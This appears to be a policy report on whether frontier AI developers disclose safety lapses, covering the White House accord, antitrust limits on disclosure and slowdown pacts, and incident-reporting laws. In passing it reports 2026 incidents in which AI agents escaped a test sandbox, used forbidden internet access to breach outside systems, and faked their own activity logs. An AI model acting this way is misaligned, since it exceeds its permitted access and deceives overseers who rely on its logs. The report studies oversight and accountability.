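The "morally binding" frontier AI safety accord that President Donald Trump and technology companies signed has four parts: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It also leaves room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In press accounts, none of the four parts requires a company to report a lapse to the public, the government or its competitors. Progress reports on a company's controls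 go to an independent committee of its own board.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, described it as in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

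In early December the signatories agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, with SpaceX in xAI's place. By 31 December each company is supposed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

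The auditors could be the most important part of the accord for disclosure, because they could confirm that a developer has reported all its lapses. But they would have to check compliance with the developer's safety framework and publish their findings, and the announced commitments don't mention either.

### Where the arrangements fall short

| | Covers noncompliance? | Reaches the public? | Can others see defection? | Does defection cost anything? |
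|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | No | Only in general terms | Not outsiders, and members only with difficulty | No announced penalty |
| OpenAI's disclosure process | No | Yes | Only if a hidden case comes out | Embarrassment if exposed |
| Anthropic's reporting rules | Partly | Partly, with redactions | Sometimes, through staff and outside reviewers | Embarrassment if exposed |
| White House accord | Possibly, through audits | No public reporting announced | Missed deadlines, yes; hidden lapses, only by an auditor | No announced penalty |

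Anthropic's rules come closest to requiring public reports of noncompliance, but they bind only Anthropic, which can change them. Rivals lose nothing by not adopting similar rules.

Public promises can still change the incentives a little, because a developer that breaks one looks worse if its lapse is exposed. In the two-developer game, a silent developer loses 10 if its lapse is exposed. If a broken promise raised that loss to 20, the average loss from silence at a 10% risk of exposure would rise from 1 to 2. That equals the loss from disclosing alongside a rival but is well below the loss of 6 from disclosing alone. A promise therefore helps most where exposure is already fairly likely.

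### Confidential sharing as a first step

Developers that shared safety lapses confidentially with each other would avoid much of the harm that public disclosure can do them, while still warning the companies best able to check for the same fault. Some details, such as a working jailbreak, are also too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum already has the legal agreements and secure channels for this, so its members would only need to add a category for failures of their own safety processes.

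A closed group can also punish free riders by excluding them. Anyone can read a public report, including a rival that never publishes one. The Forum shares only with its members, so in principle it could cut off a company that takes information and gives none. With six members, each would have a lot to lose from exclusion. But the others might struggle to tell whether a member that shares no lapses is withholding them or has found none.

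The argument against the Forum is that membership lets a company look open while the public learns nothing. The Forum described the results of its first year as promising, but outsiders can't tell whether members exchanged a few minor jailbreaks or warnings that prevented a disaster. Customers can't use reports they never see to choose the more careful developer, and officials can't tell whether the companies need regulating. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, showed that companies can belong to a respectable scheme without doing better than those outside it. The nuclear institute also kept its findings confidential, but it had the backing of an insurer and a regulator, which the Forum lacks.

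Events in 2026 offer a rough test of the sharing agreement, which was more than a year old when an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents had internet access they were forbidden to have. A confidential warning then might have prompted Anthropic to search its own tests about two months earlier than it did. But the main problem was internal communication, not unwillingness to share. The warning signs hadn't reached the right people inside OpenAI, so the company had no clear finding to pass on.

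The Forum could meet part of the objection without giving up confidentiality. If it published how many lapses each member shared, and how many of those led another member to find the same fault, outsiders could see which companies took part. Members might inflate the first number with trivial cases, but the second would be harder to inflate because it depends on what their rivals find.

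## Antitrust limits on agreements between developers

Developers could end their mutual silence by agreeing to disclose their lapses, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The legal risk depends heavily on the terms. A pact to publish lapses would give customers more information, whereas a pact to slow development after a lapse would give them weaker models than competition would have produced. In 2026, companies, officials and consumers argued almost entirely about slowing development, and much of what they said doesn't apply to disclosure.

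### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between two or more independent parties. A developer that decides alone to publish its lapses can't break this rule, even if a rival's disclosure prompted the decision. Anthropic's announcement of its three intrusions, nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, would raise an antitrust question only if the two companies had agreed on it.

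Courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave, but similar behaviour alone isn't enough. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, because each company had its own reasons not to expand.

This leaves developers considerable freedom. If disclosure is an assurance game, they could move from silence to disclosure one after the other without an agreement, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, they would need a binding agreement, and Section 1 would apply to it.

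Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without asking whether they did any harm. Lawyers call these "per se" violations. Courts assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If the harm looks obvious, they sometimes shorten the inquiry and leave the companies to justify the agreement.

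The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements and looser coordination that aim to restrict competition or have that effect. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies must prove all of this, but they may find it easier to argue from safety than in the United States.

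### Safety, silence and shared information

American courts don't accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous.

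The ruling matters only if an agreement restrains competition, so it doesn't make safety agreements illegal in themselves. Developers don't have to justify a safety agreement that doesn't restrain competition.

The case most relevant to agreements to stay silent is FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986). Insurers wanted dentists to send X-rays with their claims to check whether the treatment was necessary. A group of Indiana dentists agreed to refuse, arguing that insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients the care they needed. The Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order against them, holding that a joint effort to withhold information customers want can be unlawful even without proof that prices rose.

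Developers that agreed to keep their lapses quiet, perhaps to avoid alarming the public, would be in much the same position as the dentists. Antitrust law therefore forbids an agreement to stay silent more clearly than an agreement to disclose. But it can't end the silence in the two-developer game, because each developer there keeps quiet for its own reasons, without an agreement.

In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), makers of gypsum board had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The Supreme Court ruled mainly on criminal intent, but it also explained that exchanging information with competitors isn't automatically illegal and can even make a market more competitive. The most important considerations are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices are the most likely to harm competition.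 The eight largest gypsum companies made about 94% of national sales. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, which counts against any exchange between developers, but information about past safety failures is much less useful for running a cartel than information about current prices.

### Four possible pacts

Suppose first that the frontier developers agree to publish every breach of their safety frameworks within 30 days, using a common template. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply, but a court would very probably use the rule of reason, and it is hard to see how the agreement would harm competition. Customers could compare developers more easily, whereas the dentists in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* agreed to withhold x-rays from patients' insurers.

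The main danger is that an agreement setting a minimum for disclosure also sets a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A template that barred developers from publishing extra details, or from publishing before an agreed date, would raise a similar problem. A shared publication date is therefore safer as a deadline than as an embargo. If a third party holds the reports until all have arrived, each developer should stay free to publish its own sooner.

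Exchanging reports of safety lapses confidentially carries more antitrust risk than publishing them, because customers learn nothing from the exchange, while rivals might use it to coordinate. A report that a developer skipped a test in March is fairly harmless. If it also includes the company's decision to postpone a model until November, rivals know they can delay theirs too. Planned computing capacity, customers' names and the refunds a developer offers after a lapse are sensitive for the same reason. Safety staff could limit the risk by removing these details and keeping the reports away from sales and product teams.

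Confidentiality clauses also need careful wording. Developers can safely promise not to reveal what a rival told them, but if they also promise not to publish their own lapses, they have agreed with their rivals to keep safety problems from the public.

A promise not to use a rival's admission in advertising would reduce the disclosure penalty most directly. In the two-developer game, a developer that discloses alone loses 6. If half of that loss came from its rival's advertising, the promise would cut it to 3, and the exposure risk at which disclosing alone becomes the better choice would fall from 60% to 30%.

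But comparing products is part of competing, and customers benefit from true comparisons. The developers' best defence would be that the promise leads them to disclose information they would otherwise withhold. A court could weigh that because it is a benefit to competition, unlike the engineers' argument about safety. In California Dental Association v. FTC (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dental association's advertising restrictions without a fuller analysis, because they might have prevented misleading claims. A promise to avoid only misleading claims about a rival's admission would be much safer legally than a ban on mentioning it. Any developer could also adopt such a policy on its own.

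An agreement to slow development after a serious lapse is the riskiest of the four. It would limit what the companies produce and how quickly they improve it, and their main justification would be safety. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that a coordinated limit on releases could resemble an output restraint, which courts may condemn outright. A developer can still pause its own work after a lapse, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

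Tying a slowdown to disclosure would also discourage candour. Suppose a developer with a serious lapse must pause however the lapse becomes known, and the pause adds 5 to its losses. It then loses 11 by disclosing alone and 15 if outsiders uncover the lapse. Disclosing alone becomes the better choice only when the risk of exposure exceeds 73%, up from 60% without the pause.

| Pact | Effect on customers | Probable treatment in the US | Details that raise the risk |
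|---|---|---|---|
| Publish breaches on a common template | More information | Rule of reason, low risk | Limits on extra detail, embargoes, future release dates |
| Exchange breaches in confidence | Little direct effect | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Prices, release plans, computing capacity, a duty of silence |
| Don't advertise against a rival's admission | Fewer comparisons, perhaps more admissions | Rule of reason, possibly shortened, high risk | A ban on true statements |
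| Slow development after a lapse | Slower improvement | Possibly condemned outright | Shared schedules, limits on models the lapse didn't affect |

Penalties create a further risk. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a member for not disclosing lapses, for example, the other members might face a boycott claim. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative isn't automatically illegal. The legal risk is greater if the group has market power or controls something that a company needs in order to compete. The Forum's members are powerful, so it would need clear rules and a fair procedure for expulsions.

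### Existing ways to reduce the risk

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2000, the department cleared an electricity research institute's plan to exchange cybersecurity information among energy companies. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, these procedures often take months. That is too slow for an urgent warning about a dangerous model, but acceptable for a permanent disclosure scheme. A letter also doesn't prevent states or private plaintiffs from suing.

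The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture has notified the government, it owes successful plaintiffs only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies taking part. Such an organisation could write the common template. According to Just Security, the notification process will rarely help with AI safety because it suits formal contracts better than quick contact between researchers. A disclosure pact, however, would probably be formal.

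The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats or help each other respond to them. A developer could probably use this exemption to warn others about stolen access keys, but not to tell them that it had skipped a bioweapons evaluation.

Congress let the 2015 law lapse in autumn 2025, then revived it temporarily. According to ArcaMax, a long-term renewal was still stuck in June 2026, partly because of political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency. A draft AI bill in the House would have extended the law through fiscal 2035. In July, a summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office still described cyber threat-sharing as protected under current law. Developers can't rely on the exemption for a long-term scheme while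 its renewal is this uncertain.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors, issued in 2000. In 2026 they sought comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety. Just Security reported in August that they had issued no guidance on AI security risks. The agencies do not appear to have replaced the guidelines.

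Restoring the old text would do little for frontier developers. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to bring back the text's general safe harbour for collaborations with up to 20% of a market, but a pact among the leading developers would far exceed that limit. New guidance would have to address safety information specifically.

### The request for an exemption

The campaign for an antitrust exemption began before the incidents of July 2026. Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, offered similar wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Both attracted much less attention than an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published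 on 12 September.

Amodei urged the industry to slow down together and suggested the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal safety framework but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

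Officials criticized the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

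*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. This suspicion has some economic logic. If the leading developers slowed down together, they could spend less on training without losing ground to each other. Smaller companies outside the pact might catch up, unless new regulations slowed them as well. An exemption combined with strict regulation would therefore protect the leaders better than either would alone.

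These objections are much weaker against a disclosure pact, because a developer that publishes its failures gives customers a reason to try someone else. The pact might still help large companies if customers came to expect the disclosures and small companies couldn't afford the paperwork. The developers could reduce that problem by keeping the template short.

### What the proposed exemption would cover

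The most developed proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that exchange information about specified AI risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and models that escape human control. It would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing models, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice.

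The protection would be a defence in court. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. Recipients of information would have to limit its use for anything else. The bill wouldn't protect exchanges of prices or costs, and the department could seek to stop even a well-meant agreement if it was likely to increase the risks overall.

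For disclosure, the bill best fits a confidential exchange. A model's escape from a test environment would clearly count as a covered risk, and a skipped bioweapons evaluation probably would. It fits public reports less well, because companies can't control how the public uses them. But a pact to publish is already the safest of the four and needs protection least.

The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose could also expose a disclosure pact to legal challenge. Developers might join partly so that none of them looks worse than its rivals, and a plaintiff could use that commercial motive to argue that safety wasn't their only purpose. Congress could avoid the problem by protecting safety disclosures whatever the companies' motives, as long as the reports contain no prices or release plans.

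### The slowdown lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now sells xAI's Grok models, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs cite the executives' responses to the essay as evidence (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed and, according to the plaintiffs, committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also cite a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since July.

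Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's mention of a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. Their case doesn't depend on leaked emails or on the safety concerns being fake. If courts accept this reasoning, publicly asking for legal clarity could itself become risky.

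The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs also concede that the effect on products hasn't appeared yet, but they argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. Subscribers would lose $120 million a year, and since antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, the companies could owe $360 million.

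A disclosure pact would give plaintiffs no comparable loss to claim, because subscribers would get the same model for the same price and know more about it. The developers could also admit the agreement and show that it did no harm, whereas in a slowdown case their safest argument is that they never agreed.

The difference matters for public conditional promises, such as "we will publish if our rivals do". A court might treat such a promise as an offer and a rival's announcement as acceptance. The FTC can even act against an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had suggested to a rival, during a call with analysts, how they could end a price war. But that invitation concerned prices, and an invitation to publish safety lapses would be a strange target for enforcement. Anthropic took a bigger legal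 risk when it wrote, in an essay quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

No court has ruled on the subscribers' claims. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. When Levine last updated the account on 3 October, no judge had allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

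### Whether fear of antitrust keeps developers quiet

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the fear is unfounded. Felstead's examples include sharing information about incidents and near misses, and agreeing to pause development. The two carry very different legal risks, but a cautious company lawyer may discourage both.

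There is some evidence of this caution in testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, about rivals that copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. According to a Just Security article by writers whose institute advised the Senate bill's sponsors, he testified that members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify such copying, and that because of antitrust concerns they hadn't discussed how to counter it. Countering it might mean jointly refusing customers, which is legally riskier than describing a past mistake, so the example is weaker evidence of caution about disclosing lapses.

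The lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, according to the summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The Forum's sharing agreement supports this view, since six competitors signed it without an exemption. But the agreement took a year to prepare, which suggests that legal caution may still have slowed them.

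Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber asked them about slowing or coordinating releases, not about disclosing failures. If they thought existing law could handle genuine cooperation on releases, they would presumably worry less about an agreement to disclose failures.

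Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026), said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they had legal protection. Fear of antitrust could explain why developers don't exchange confidential lists of failures. But a developer can already publish its own lapses without an agreement, so that fear can't explain why Meta and xAI have published so little about theirs.

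A review letter would probably be enough to reassure most company lawyers about a confidential exchange. The case for legislation is much stronger for a slowdown pact, because guidance from federal agencies wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing and a court might refuse to consider the pact's safety benefits.

### Lobbying together for a disclosure law

Developers can also ask the government to make disclosure compulsory. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to a genuine attempt to influence legislation, even one intended to damage a competitor. Frontier developers could therefore draft a disclosure bill together and promote it openly. If it passed, the law would require each of them to publish its lapses, so they wouldn't need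 a pact.

This protection covers asking the government for a law, but not what companies do to press for it. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even though it sought a change in the law. Developers that agreed to slow down until Congress regulated them could also violate antitrust law. An agreement to publish their safety lapses while they waited would carry little antitrust risk.

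## Legal duties that apply to every developer

If the law required every frontier developer to report its lapses, none would have to fear being the only one to do so. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. But as of December 2026, US reporting laws covered almost none of the year's known lapses, and neither they nor the EU's rules set a deadline for reporting a plain breach of a developer's own safety framework.

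### How a duty changes the choice

In the two-developer game, a developer loses 6 by disclosing alone and 2 by disclosing alongside its rival. Under a disclosure duty, a developer that expects its rival to comply therefore expects to lose 2 instead of 6 by disclosing. The duty also adds a legal penalty to the loss of 10 that a silent developer suffers if its hidden lapse comes out.

Even if a developer expects its rivals to comply, it still gains by hiding its own lapse unless the penalty is large. With a 10% risk of exposure, the expected loss from staying silent is only 1.

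With a moderate penalty, a developer's compliance depends on whether it trusts its rival to comply. Suppose the exposure risk is 20% and the penalty is 10. A developer that stays silent then expects to lose 4. If it thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply, it also expects to lose 4 by disclosing, so it complies only if it thinks the likelihood is higher. A weakly enforced law therefore works better when developers can see each other obeying it, which is hard if every report is confidential.

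The duty must also cover the specific lapse. If a developer publishes a lapse that the law doesn't require it to report, it is still disclosing unilaterally, and a rival with the same lapse can lawfully say nothing.

### Four sets of rules

The table compares two state laws, the EU's rules and the cyber-incident rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

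| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines available since August 2026 | Yes |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 operations | Public companies |
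| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Cyber incident that is material to investors |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
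| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | SEC and the public |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No general publication | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No single cap |
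| Must a developer report a plain framework breach? | No | No | Not as an incident | No |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
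- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Every company that trains a frontier model must report, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so.

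New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident but starts the reporting period at a different point. The 72 hours begin when a developer either concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it gives the new office power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting section takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois has enacted a third state law with the same definition.

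In Europe, the AI Act is binding, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. The code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Developers that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", but they don't have those fixed deadlines.

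The SEC rule is the only one of the four that makes a company tell the public straight away. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The rule covers Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and would cover Anthropic once it lists its shares. But it concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it may not apply when a company's model breaks into somebody else's. An incident must also be material, meaning that it matters to investors, and few model incidents would be material to a company as large as Alphabet.

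The fines differ far more than the deadlines. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of sales for Anthropic at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that rate would bring in about $67 billion, so an EU fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum. Only the EU's fine is large enough to matter much to a leading developer, though a state investigation or lawsuit could do harm in other ways.

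### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the first major test of SB 53, which had been in force for about six months. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was limited, so only the law's rule on deception could apply.

Arnold and Llerena split that rule into three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, the public didn't know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. Third, the incident must show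 a materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

On 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their full accounts, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the condition about deception look much easier to meet. It is still doubtful whether the breach meets the condition about catastrophic risk, and California doesn't appear to have changed its position.

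The definition is flawed because a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether to report. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are meant to produce that kind of information. A company that wants to stay silent can also treat any uncertainty as a reason not to report.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover the German wiki or intrusions by models from Anthropic and Meta. Mission Local also reports that Meta had publicised an incident, which would mean Meta has disclosed more than it otherwise appears to have. By the reasoning that California applied to OpenAI, Google's three intrusions probably fell below the threshold too. SB 53 therefore put little pressure on Google to disclose them before *The Wall Street Journal* called.

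The EU's rules went further. OpenAI reported both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki to European authorities, though it is unclear whether officials knew about the wiki before the public did. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the industry. A report to the EU can start an investigation, as OpenAI found, but it doesn't show customers which other companies have had similar problems.

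It is also hard to tell whether developers are complying with California's law. State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists no incidents, that could be because none qualified, or because developers hid some or failed to notice them.

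### A breach without an incident

If a developer promises to test a model for bioweapons risks but releases it without the test, and no harm results, no rule in the table requires the developer to report the omission as an incident.

SB 53 does address such a breach in other ways. A large developer must comply with its own framework or face a fine. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can't make materially false or misleading claims about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A careful reader of the published summaries might notice that a promised test is missing, but the developer doesn't have to point it out.

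The law also makes hidden lapses more likely to come out by protecting some employees who report violations to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and generally share these reports with directors and officers every quarter. But the strongest protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

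The EU's code comes closest to requiring a noncompliance report. Developers that sign it agree to review at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and to record any breaches and the reasons for them. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and could discover a breach that way, but the public would not automatically hear about it.

Lawmakers could require developers to report material breaches of their frameworks, but that alone would treat developers unequally. If two developers skip the same test and only one had promised to run it, only that one has a breach to report. Companies would then have a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires them to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so outsiders could see if they weakened it. A common minimum standard would address the problem more directly, because every developer would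 have to report failures to meet the same requirements.

### The White House's demand

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House task force demanded that every AI company report such incidents immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government, according to Hoefer.

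The next day, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for dealing with incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents. The three were CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity, the standards institute NIST, and the National Security Agency. The agencies define a "control incident" by an agent's uninstructed actions, not by the harm it does, and exclude cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions.

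The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The agencies set up channels for companies to share what they learn.

These federal definitions would cover far more of the 2026 incidents than SB 53 does. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both look like control incidents. A skipped evaluation still wouldn't count, because it involves no action by a model.

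But the practices are voluntary, and the task force named no penalty for ignoring its demand. Merken and Scarcella found in September that no federal law broadly required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hadn't caused concrete harm, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed one since. A company that ignores the White House might face political retaliation, which would be a real but unpredictable deterrent. If developers expect officials to punish a candid report as readily as a concealed incident, the demand could even make them less willing to report.

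SB 53 offers one way to give federal standards legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal version then violates state law if it fails to comply. But developers can keep following California's narrower definition, so this route wouldn't bind a company that wants to report as little as possible.

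### Proposals for broader duties

Congress has several proposals to choose from. One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by a model, such as trying to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Merken and Scarcella also describe a proposal for a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could seek evidence that a company was taking precautions. Officials could discover skipped safety tests this way, but only if they asked for the relevant evidence.

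*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) bases its case for federal incident reporting on the view that the year's failures came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards, some of them years old, could have prevented. If that is right, regulators could write much of the reporting duty in familiar security terms and wouldn't have to decide whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

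Anthropic has also been circulating a bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single federal duty would be simpler for developers than several state ones. But if Congress removed the state duties without creating a stronger replacement, developers could more easily stay silent about safety lapses without breaking the law.

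GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations:

- Require reports of near misses.
- Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
- Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- Specify what data developers must preserve.
- Test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

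Broader definitions would require developers to disclose more lapses, but tracing agents and preserving data may do more to discourage silence. Researchers had only indirect clues to who was running the agents on the German wiki. If every agent carried a reliable identifier, a developer would find it much harder to keep such an episode quiet. A rule on preserving test records would help expose skipped tests, which identifiers wouldn't reveal.

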